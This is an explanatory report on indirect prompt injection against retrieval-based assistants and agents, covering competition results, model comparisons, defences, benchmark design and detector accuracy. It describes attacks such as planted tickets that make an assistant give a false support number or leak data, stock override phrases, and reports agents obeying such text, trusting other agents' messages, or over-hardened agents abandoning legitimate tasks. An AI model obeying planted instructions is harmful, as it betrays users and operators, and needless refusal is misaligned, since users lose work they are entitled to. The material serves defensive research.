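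De Stefano and colleagues found that the other passages in the context can protect against false statements, but Zhang and colleagues found no such protection against soft failures. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from four to ten, the soft-failure rate stayed above 93% on both versions of Llama 2 and rose from 86% to 92% on Mistral. The rise on Mistral was about six questions, so it may be due to chance. Accurate pages don't contradict a claim that the sources disagree, and a longer list of sources might even make that claim more believable.

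There is less evidence about position. The closest comes from Yin and colleagues' shopping assistant, where the language model used as a reranker promoted an altered listing more often from tenth place than from sixth. They tested this with one model and one kind of prompt, so the best position for an attacker may differ with others.

Training can make a model more or less vulnerable to injected instructions. In Chang and colleagues' tests on open models, versions trained to follow instructions were generally easier to hijack than the base versions, because they also followed the attacker's instructions more faithfully. Developers who train a model to follow instructions therefore also have to teach it when not to follow them. Larger models in these tests were no safer than smaller ones.

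### How current models compare

Many of the recent results come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one from early 2026, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. None of the models resisted every attack. An earlier competition, in March and April 2025, had a similar result. The Decoder reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks, of which over 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

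Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that developers use in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July. The December figures are from Gray Swan's public tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

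| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July, Schneier |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July, Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July, Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | September, OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | September, OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December, iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December, Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December, iAfrica |

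GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, even though both developers allowed 15 attempts. The choice of attacks or the model's settings may have differed. Comparisons within one source are therefore safer than comparisons across the whole table, and the small gap between Opus 5 and Argon doesn't show which resists injection better. The gap between the best closed models and the two weakest models in the tracker is too large for such differences in testing to explain. Companies that run an open model on their own servers should not assume it resists injection as well as the leading commercial models do.

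Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private testing for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes Nemotron. Google's model also has a separate safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class", but complains that the report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them.

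### Attempts and settings

Extra attempts raise the success rate sharply. For Opus 5, the rate was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an older model's rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The actual figure is much lower, probably because some test scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. A company can't tell from the average rate for one attempt which kind of scenario its system resembles.

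Whether an injected instruction succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. By July, Anthropic had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

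In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, the agent could read a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often this happens in real use. The result still suggests that the problem Chang and colleagues suspected, an agent trusting messages from other agents, persisted in models far newer than GPT-4o.

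Most of these results are for attacks with plainly harmful aims. The Gray Swan benchmark in OpenAI's system card, for example, covers data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. A model that has learned to resist such instructions might still pass on a false support number, since that looks like an ordinary part of an answer. Like those from frozen-context tests, the results also leave out most of the difficulty of getting the planted text retrieved from a large corpus.

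### Training models to rank their sources

The instruction hierarchy that OpenAI trains its models to follow seems to hold better against users than against retrieved documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The attacks were different, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. The gap may exist because a retrieved document often contains instructions the model should use, such as the steps for descaling a coffee machine, and the model has to judge which of them serve the user's request.

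In StruQ, short for structured queries, the application uses reserved tokens to separate instructions from data in the input, and the developer trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction part. SecAlign adds preference training. Each training example pairs an input with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injected instruction, and the model is trained to prefer the first.

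Like role tags, these markers work only if the model follows them, and Ahmed and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed without the relevant training. Both methods also require access to the model's parameters, so Chang and colleagues left them out of their tests on GPT-4o. A company that rents a model from a commercial provider can't add either method itself.

Developers also train models against automated attackers, which can produce far more examples than human testers could. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker is a language model trained to find weaknesses, and OpenAI used the attacks it found to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for the internal tests behind the 99.79% figure. A model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against a new one, so the outside benchmark is a useful check on that figure.

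Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger set failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11.

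Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen ones that were easy to attack. But the larger set also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools had mostly found a few tricks and reworded them thousands of times. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ordinary attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of agent tasks. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

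Training can also make a model too cautious. Help Net Security notes that agents hardened with standard methods may learn to give up whenever something in the data looks suspicious. This stops the attacker from taking control but lets a planted document block the user's task, just as a refusal does. PIPETTE avoided this in at least one test, where the trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

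### Limiting what the system may do

David C recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software, which could do this by removing any one of the three conditions for a data leak. If the help assistant has read a customer's ticket, the software could stop it from opening other customers' records, or let it open them but block outgoing email and external links. Either restriction prevents the leak even if the model follows the injected instruction.

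Information-flow control applies this idea more systematically. The software labels each piece of data by its source and carries the label over to anything the model produces from it. In the help assistant, it could work like this:

1. A customer files a ticket, and the software labels its text as untrusted.
2. The retriever returns the ticket, and the model reads it along with the returns policy.
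3. The model requests a refund, and the software gives that request the untrusted label too.
4. A fixed rule forbids refunds on untrusted requests, so the software blocks it or sends it to a person.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a system of this kind, called FIDES, to prevent indirect injection in agents deterministically, using fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. Labels could also help in a multi-agent system, where the agent that runs a script may have no indication that the script began as text in a stranger's email. However, the protection depends on the quality of the labels and rules, and a single tool outside the system could leave a gap.

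The main objection is that a strict rule would make the system less useful by blocking many of the refunds that staff want, as David C's rule on privileges would. Limits on tools also don't prevent a false support number or a deliberately vague answer, because the model can write either without a tool.

Asking the user to confirm important actions is less restrictive. In simulated workplace tasks, OpenAI tested a policy that tells the model when to ask for approval. The tasks did not test for injection, but the errors included some of the actions an attacker might want. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer errors without the policy, the overall rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks did not fall.

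The policy in OpenAI's test is an instruction, so an injected instruction could compete with it. Software that blocks every payment until someone approves it would not have this weakness. But the person approving the payment needs to see the actual recipient and amount, because the planted ticket could make the model misstate them in a summary.

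## How synthetic prompt sets are built and what they leave out

Researchers often compare models and defences on synthetic prompt sets. To build these sets, they write or generate instructions to inject and combine them with chosen tasks and contexts. The sets measure how often a model obeys an instruction that is already in its input, but they give much less information about how often a planted document would succeed against a working retrieval system.

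### Building a test case

To test the coffee-machine company's assistant in this way, a researcher would start with a task, such as answering a question about returns. The researcher would then choose:

- a clean context, such as an email that states the returns policy;
- an injected instruction, such as telling the assistant to give out a false support number;
- a template, which sets the wording around the instruction and its position in the email.

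A script combines these parts, sends the result to the model and searches the answer for the false number. If the model has tools, the script may check whether the model called the one the attacker wanted.

The script can pair every context with every instruction, so the number of prompts grows quickly. BIPIA, an early benchmark by Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), tests questions about web content by placing each of 75 instructions at 3 positions in each of 100 news articles, which makes 22,500 prompts. These are not independent trials, because a model that obeys an instruction in one article will probably obey it in many others. The result therefore depends heavily on which 75 instructions the researchers chose, and a confidence interval that treats every prompt as independent would be much too narrow.

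### BIPIA, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and LLM-PIRATE

| Set | Test cases | Parts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 86,250 | 400 contexts, 125 instructions, 3 positions | Fixed rules, a judge model or a language detector finds the attacker's result |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 17 user requests, 62 attacker instructions | The model calls the attacker's tool |
| AgentDojo | 629 | 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals | Code finds the attacker's change in the simulated environment |
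| LLM-PIRATE | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |

Yi and colleagues describe BIPIA in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. The benchmark's five tasks are summarising news articles and answering questions about emails, news, tables and code. The group wrote 250 malicious instructions and set half aside for training defences.

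On average, the 25 models in the study followed the injected instruction in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 31.0%. GPT-4's rate was 39.2% for summaries but 15.2% for questions about emails. Yi and colleagues suspect that the template caused part of this gap, because it put the user's question after the document in the question-answering tasks but put nothing after the document in the summarising task. Injected instructions also worked better at the end of a document than at the beginning or in the middle.

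Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *InjecAgent* to test models that use tools. GPT-4 drafted the user requests and attacker instructions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. In one case, a user asks for a dentist's reviews, and the tool returns a single review containing only the attacker's instruction. The test starts after the tool has returned that review. Data theft succeeds only if the model makes two calls, one to fetch the private data and another to send it to the attacker. A GPT-4 agent with a standard prompt followed 23.6% of the attacker's instructions.

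*AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), is a simulated environment in which an agent chooses its own tools. Its four parts imitate an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Within each part, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

After each run, code checks what changed, such as whether money left an account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method over a judge model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Their attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

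*LLM-PIRATE* is a framework for testing how vulnerable a model is to indirect injection. According to its abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, its developers used it to generate a test set and found high attack success rates on most of the leading models they tried. The abstract gives no figures, so it can't be used to compare those results with results from the other three sets.

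### Collections of single prompts

Some well-known data sets contain only prompts, often labeled as malicious or benign. They have no retrieved document, and usually no user's question for the injected text to interfere with. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes one such data set, Tensor Trust, which contains more than 563,000 attacks that people wrote while playing an online game. These attacks show what people type when they try to make a model break its rules, but the players write directly to the model.

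Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), merged twenty public data sets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Some of the twenty were full benchmarks with documents and tools, but each record in the merged collection is a single attack instruction. Damianakis and Psounis say researchers should still run evaluations on the original benchmarks.

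A company could use a synthetic prompt set to find varied wording for its own tests, but the set can't show whether a model would follow the same words in the middle of a customer's support ticket.

### Seven assumptions

The table lists seven common assumptions in synthetic sets and how each affects the measured risk if the others stay the same. Few sets make all seven, and AgentDojo avoids several.

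| Assumption | What happens in a real system | Effect on the measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text is always in the input | It has to outrank other chunks | Overstates |
| The user's question fits the planted text | Users ask whatever they need to know | Overstates |
| The context is short and clean | The model reads several passages, some with correct answers or harmless instructions | Either |
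| The wording is stock | Attackers may use familiar phrases or ordinary prose | Either |
| The instruction has nothing to do with the user's task | An attacker can write it to suit a likely question | Understates |
| The injected instruction is fixed | An attacker may revise it after a failure | Understates |
| Success is a particular string or tool call | Harm can take other forms, and the string can appear harmlessly | Either |

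### Guaranteed exposure and convenient questions

BIPIA pastes the document into the prompt, and InjecAgent assumes the poisoned tool response has already arrived. Chang and colleagues list other ways studies guarantee exposure, such as building a corpus with a single malicious text or requiring the user's question to contain special trigger words. When they tested a bare instruction, it never reached the top five results on any corpus, so guaranteeing exposure can overstate an attack's success rate by as much as the entire measured rate.

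AgentDojo is more demanding because the agent has to open the email or file that contains the injected instruction. But each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, and AgentDojo uses these lists to place the instructions where the agent would look. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can do its job safely when a relevant document contains an attack, but not whether a search would pick that document from thousands of others.

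Zhan and colleagues also adjusted their tool responses to match the user requests. If the user asked for notes about a budget, for example, the response contained notes about a budget. This makes the test case coherent, but a real attacker has to plant the document before anyone asks the question. Xu and colleagues found that few evaluation papers focus on this difficulty.

### Short, clean contexts

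A BIPIA prompt contains one email, article, table or piece of code. In the dentist example from InjecAgent, the model receives no genuine reviews. The coffee-machine company's assistant, however, would usually receive a planted ticket alongside the returns policy and several help pages.

Extra relevant text can make an attack much less effective. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by adding more passages with correct answers to standard question sets. On Natural Questions, the success rate of one injection attack, designed with access to the retriever's parameters, fell from 97% to 14%. The score for retrieving the planted texts also fell, from 0.93 to 0.26, so much of the protection came from competition during retrieval. The correct passages seem to have helped during generation too, because retrieving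 more passages on the expanded sets exposed the model to more planted text but did not make the attacks succeed more often.

The attacks in that comparison were meant to make the system give a particular wrong answer. The clean passages contradicted that answer, as they did in De Stefano and colleagues' tests, so the protection may not extend to instructions to take an action.

Clean contexts can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that ignores all instructions in documents would do well on a test set where every instruction is malicious, but a support assistant has to use the helpful ones. Training it to use them may also make it follow more of the harmful ones. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes helpful third-party instructions and longer workflows, which should make this problem easier to see.

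Longer inputs also complicate scoring. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models raw web pages with their server headers, 25.8% of runs ended in errors, compared with 0.7% for plain text, because the pages were too long for some models. Counting these errors as failed attacks lowers the attack success rate, even though the errors are not evidence that the models resist injection. Zhan and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from their main measure for this reason.

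### Stock wording

InjecAgent shows how stock wording can distort a result in either direction. Zhan and colleagues ran every case twice, once with the attacker's plain request and once with a well-known phrase before it telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The phrase raised the attack success rate from 23.6% to 47.0% for GPT-4 but lowered it from 11.4% to 3.4% for Claude 2. A test that used only the prompts with this phrase would have made Claude 2 look much safer than it was against the plain request.

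Both models are old, but researchers still use similar templates. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) tests a defence against seven attack methods, four of which date from 2022 or 2023. A developer can easily train a model to resist well-known templates, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect that training.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that their attacks became only slightly more effective when the wording included details about the system or the user, such as the user's name.

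### Unrelated and fixed instructions

Many synthetic sets combine tasks and instructions mechanically. InjecAgent pairs each of its 62 attacker instructions with each of its 17 user requests, so a request for dentist reviews may come with an instruction to move files or transfer money. A model could detect the change of subject and refuse.

BIPIA includes instructions that redirect the model to an unrelated task and others that change its answer to the user's question. Yi and colleagues found that those that changed the answer succeeded more often, especially with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They suggest that these instructions may not conflict with the original task, which would make the model more likely to follow them.

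An attacker limited to a fixed instruction also cannot adapt to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a defence against any specific attack is easy to build, so a fair test needs an attacker who adapts. They therefore designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks, but many studies still run only its standard ones.

A fixed instruction may be realistic when the attacker is a customer who files one ticket and never sees the assistant's answer, but attackers can practise elsewhere. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. Attacks from the contest also succeeded 37% of the time on coding tasks and 28% to 45% on file-management tasks.

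### What counts as success

A string match is easy to run and consistent, but it can count a warning about the injected instruction as a successful attack, or miss an answer that serves the attacker in different words. A warning also doesn't prove that the attack failed. Khodayari and colleagues read the outputs of their 5,200 runs and found six in which the model identified the injected instruction and still followed it.

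Tool calls are clearer evidence, but a model may make the attacker's call without reading any instruction from the attacker. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that in InjecAgent a model may choose the harmful tool by mistake. The researchers added two more tools to each case to make this less likely. Running each case without the injected instruction would show how often it happens.

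A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but the result depends on the judge's instructions. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses BIPIA with a judge that counts any influence from the injected instruction as a successful attack and favours "true" in unclear cases. An answer that completes the user's task and briefly mentions the attacker's task would count. Yi and colleagues' original scoring also uses fixed rules and language detection, so two BIPIA results may not be comparable even for the same model.

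An attack can also fail because the model is not capable enough to carry it out. In AgentDojo, stronger models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. Attacks also fail when test cases are badly written. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted for InjecAgent lacked details that the tool needed, and Zhan and colleagues had to add them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a useful check in AgentDojo that gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request to see whether the agent can do it at all.

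### Benchmark instructions and real ones

No published study appears to have directly compared the wording and aims of benchmark instructions with those of instructions found on the web. The closest is by Damianakis and Psounis, who sorted instructions by how they try to influence the model and compared 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks with 4,000 from the LLMail-Inject contest and with 13 publicly disclosed incidents. One instruction can use several methods, so the columns add up to more than the total.

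| Method | Benchmarks | Contest | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives or changes an instruction | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Imitates the format of a trusted source | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Disguises the text | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Gives a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Places the model in a different role or situation | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Restricts the form of the answer | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

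Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks underrepresent the methods attackers use against a live defence. The evidence is strong for disguised text but weaker for giving the model a reason to comply, because one benchmark, ASB, supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and almost none of those give a reason. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates that give a reason would be about 52% instead of 29%, much closer to the contest's 67%. The share that use disguised text would rise only to about 9%.

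The contest is also an imperfect model of real attacks. Its participants had to get past detectors, so they had reason to disguise their text, and the sample includes failed attempts. The incidents look less like the contest entries, although 13 cases are too few for firm conclusions. Damianakis and Psounis note that the important trick in many incidents was how the text reached the model, such as through a hidden comment, or how data left the system, such as through an image link. A test set made by pasting plain text into a prompt leaves out both the delivery method and the route by which data leaves.

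Data theft is a much more common aim in two benchmarks than in the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, although the comparison is rough. It is the aim of 32 of the 62 attacker instructions in InjecAgent, but only 13 of the 15,387 instructions found on the web. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, it is the aim on 6,887 of 38,675 attacked pages, or 18%. Task disruption is the aim on 34% of those pages, compared with 58% of the instructions in the web scan.

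Benchmarks need not copy the proportions of attack goals found on the web, because a successful theft does more harm than a page that makes a model return random numbers, and web scans miss private inboxes and ticket queues. But an average over a benchmark's chosen goals doesn't estimate the risk from any particular group of attackers. InjecAgent also has no category for misleading answers, which are the main risk for an assistant that only answers questions. BrowseSafe++ includes misinformation, but on only 3% of its attacked pages.

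Both collections consist mostly of direct commands. BrowseSafe++ labels 96% of its instructions as explicit, and nearly all of the instructions collected from the web try to replace the model's task. The search method partly explains this similarity, because Khodayari and colleagues took some of their search phrases from research on attacks and benchmarks.

The web and benchmark instructions differ more clearly in where they are placed. About 87% of the web instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page, while in BrowseSafe++ only about 8% are in places that a browser normally hides, such as comments, attributes and hidden form fields. The benchmark may still be closer to what a retrieval system reads, since many parsers discard those parts of a page.

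### The case for synthetic sets

A synthetic set lets a researcher change one thing at a time. Zhan and colleagues could attribute the change in GPT-4's rate to the stock phrase because the rest of each case stayed the same. In a live system, a new phrase would also change the document's embedding, its rank and possibly the other passages the model reads.

Repeating a test on another model is also easy. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on the same four parts of AgentDojo, with the same scoring. Testing each model inside a different company's system would mix differences between the models with differences between the companies' corpora, retrievers and permissions.

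Synthetic prompt sets are easy to run because nobody has to build a corpus, index it or expose real users to an attack. A company can therefore run one every time it changes a prompt or model. A sudden rise in how often the model follows planted instructions would be worth investigating, even if the absolute rate were a poor measure of the company's actual risk.

Synthetic sets also measure how often a model obeys the injected instructions it reads, which an end-to-end test can hide. If a planted ticket rarely reaches the model, the end-to-end success rate will be low even if the model obeys every injected instruction it reads. The company might then discover the weakness only after replacing its retriever. A frozen-context test estimates the probability of obedience given exposure, which is one of the factors that Yin and colleagues multiplied to follow attacks through a shopping assistant.

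AgentDojo also measures whether the agent still completes the user's task during an attack. In the original study, most models' task completion rates fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack, a drop that the attack success rate alone would not show.

### Whether a frozen-context test is a worst case

The success rate in a frozen-context test is an upper bound on the risk in a real system only under narrow conditions, even though the test removes the attacker's hardest step.

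Let r(x, q) be the chance that planted text x reaches the model when a user asks question q. Let o(x, q, C) be the chance that the model obeys it when the rest of the input is C. Averaging over the questions gives

end-to-end rate = E[ r(x, q) · o(x, q, C) ],

frozen-context rate = E[ o(x, q, C) ].

Since r can't be greater than 1, the end-to-end rate can't exceed the frozen-context rate if both tests use the same planted text, questions and surrounding input.

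These conditions often don't hold. A retriever and reranker change the other passages and their order, which changes C. An attacker who needs to get a document retrieved will also change x by adding text about the user's likely question. In both Yin and colleagues' shopping study and Chang and colleagues' Enron experiment, some attacks with such text did better end to end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coffee-machine company tests its assistant on 50 stock instructions and the model follows 4% of them. A customer then files a ticket that presents a false support number as part of the returns procedure. The ticket reaches the model for 30% of questions about returns, and the model passes on the number in 40% of those cases. The end-to-end rate for those questions is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, three times the 4% that was supposed to be the upper bound.

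The choice of instructions creates a more general problem. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text most likely to succeed among all texts of a given length. A benchmark reports the average success rate of the texts its designers chose. An average can't exceed the maximum, so, apart from sampling error, the benchmark result is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve in the same contexts.

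LLMail-Inject suggests that the gap can be large. Attacks entered in the contest had to be retrieved from an email database, get past defences and trigger a tool call with the correct details. According to the paper, these attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 58% against GPT-4o. On existing benchmarks, attacks on the same models succeeded less than 5% of the time.

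Those percentages don't describe a typical attempt. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of distinct submissions to this contest and a similar one succeeded, and the LLMail-Inject researchers selected their evaluation sets by difficulty. But an attacker needs only one text that works. AgentDojo partly accounts for this by letting researchers run several attacks on each case and count the case as a success if any of them works. The resulting success rate is closer to the maximum an attacker could achieve, but it still reflects only the attacks that somebody thought to include.

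## Detectors on real retrieved text

A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injected instruction. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the text or holds it for a person to check. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) calls detectors the easiest defence to deploy, because a company can add one without changing the model or the rest of the system.

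The coffee-machine company could put a detector at any of three points:

- At indexing, it checks each chunk once, before anyone asks a question. It can be slow, and it can use evidence from the original file, such as white text on a white background. But a false alarm removes the chunk from every later answer.
- After retrieval, it checks only the top-k chunks and can take the user's question into account. This adds a delay to every question.
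- Just before generation, it checks everything the model is about to read, including text from other tools. That input also contains the developer's own instructions, which can set off an alarm themselves.

The detectors Liu tested accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Most ignore any text past their limit, so they could miss an instruction near the end of a long document.

### How often an alarm is right

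A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of injected texts that it flags, and its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A person looking at an alarm wants to know the detector's precision, which is the chance that a flagged text really contains an injected instruction. Precision depends on s, f and the base rate, b, the share of all checked passages that contain an injected instruction.

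Suppose the detector checks N passages. Of these, bN contain an injected instruction, and the detector flags sbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Therefore

precision = s b / (s b + f (1 − b)),

and the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, is 1 − precision.

The table shows the result for a detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 2.8%.

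| Base rate | True alarms per million passages | False alarms per million passages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 14,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 25,200 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 27,720 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 27,997 | 0.35% |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of one in two, which is common in benchmarks, nearly every alarm is correct. At one in 10,000, the company would have to review more than 280 alarms to find one injected instruction. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only to 0.36%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the same as the base rate.

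Nobody has published the base rate of injected instructions in a company's ticket queue. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, it was about 8 pages in a million. The rate among retrieved passages can differ from the rate in the corpus. The retriever rarely selects a bare instruction, but it may select an optimised one whenever somebody asks the question it targets. A company can raise the base rate by checking only text that outsiders can write. If one new ticket in 100 contained an injected instruction, about a quarter of the alarms on new tickets would be correct.

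False alarms also add up within a single question. If the retriever returns five harmless chunks and each has an independent 2.8% chance of setting off the detector, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.972⁵, or about 13%. Roughly one ordinary question in eight would lose at least one chunk, possibly the one with the answer.

### Four guards on altered product listings

Yin and colleagues tested four detectors, which they call guards, on the altered listings from their shopping study. Three were off-the-shelf models: Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, both from Meta, and Qwen3Guard. The fourth was a copy of Prompt Guard 2 that they trained further on their own attacks.

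The balanced test had equal numbers of altered and clean listings. The other test used the ten listings that the reranker had ordered for each query, usually one altered and nine clean. The group reported F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity s in one figure:

F1 = 2Ps / (P + s).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Because precision depends on the base rate, F1 does too. The table gives F1 as a percentage. The results for off-the-shelf detectors are from the balanced test.

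| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Trained guard, balanced | Trained guard, about 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.2 |
| CORE-review | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 | 84.4 |
| TAP | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 78.9 |
| Instruction override | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 79.2 |
| STS | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 | 82.1 |
| SRP | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 | 82.6 |
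| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 | 76.2 |

The attacks in the first three rows succeeded most often in the complete shopping system, and the off-the-shelf guards missed most of them. Qwen3Guard had the best result in those rows, 42.3% on TAP, which corresponds to catching only about a quarter of the altered listings. Half the listings were altered, but more than half of Llama Guard's alarms on the two CORE attacks were false, so it flagged clean listings more often than altered ones.

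Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms in this test and caught the instruction override, which openly tells the model what to do. It missed the CORE texts, which are closer to persuasion and contain little that a detector looking for commands would find.

The trained guard averaged 96.9% on balanced data and 81.2% when about one in ten inputs was an attack, where 29% of its alarms were false. Yin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the imbalance rather than to an overactive guard, and the imbalance does explain most of them. The balanced results imply a false positive rate of about 2.8% and, for most of the attacks, a sensitivity of around 99%, as in the worked example. With those rates, the formula predicts that about 20% of alarms would be false at one in ten, compared with the 29% observed.

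The remaining gap may come from queries where the retriever had dropped the altered listing from the top ten, which would put the true base rate below one in ten. The share of false alarms was highest for the instruction override (33.8%), which the retriever dropped most often, and lowest for CORE-reason (25.2%), which it dropped least. The guard may also have flagged the other nine products slightly more often than the clean listings in the balanced test.

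The group trained this guard on only 104 queries and tested it on different ones, but all seven attacks appeared in both sets. The test therefore shows that the guard can recognise the output of these seven tools on new products. It provides little evidence that the guard would catch text from a new tool or text that a seller writes by hand. Yin and colleagues conclude that the threat is narrower than it seemed because the attacks are easy to detect, but this holds only while attackers keep using the same tools.

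### Harmless text that sets off alarms

Much of the text a company stores consists of commands. A coffee-machine manual, for example, includes instructions to unplug the machine, press two buttons at once and ignore the warning light until the tank is full. Recipes, safety notices and returns policies are written in the same way. A detector that has learned to associate words such as "ignore" with attacks may flag all of these documents.

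NotInject, a test set introduced in *InjecGuard* (2024), measures how often detectors flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. Its developers compared known attacks with ordinary user messages and listed the words that were much more common in the attacks. They removed irrelevant words from the list, then had language models write harmless sentences using the words that remained. The set has 113 sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and any alarm is false because all the sentences are harmless.

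*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the guard Granite flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. The counts are small (Granite's 10.6% is 12 of 113 sentences), and a page from a manual may contain far more than three trigger words. The sentences also resemble messages that users type, so the results don't show how a detector would treat a retrieved document.

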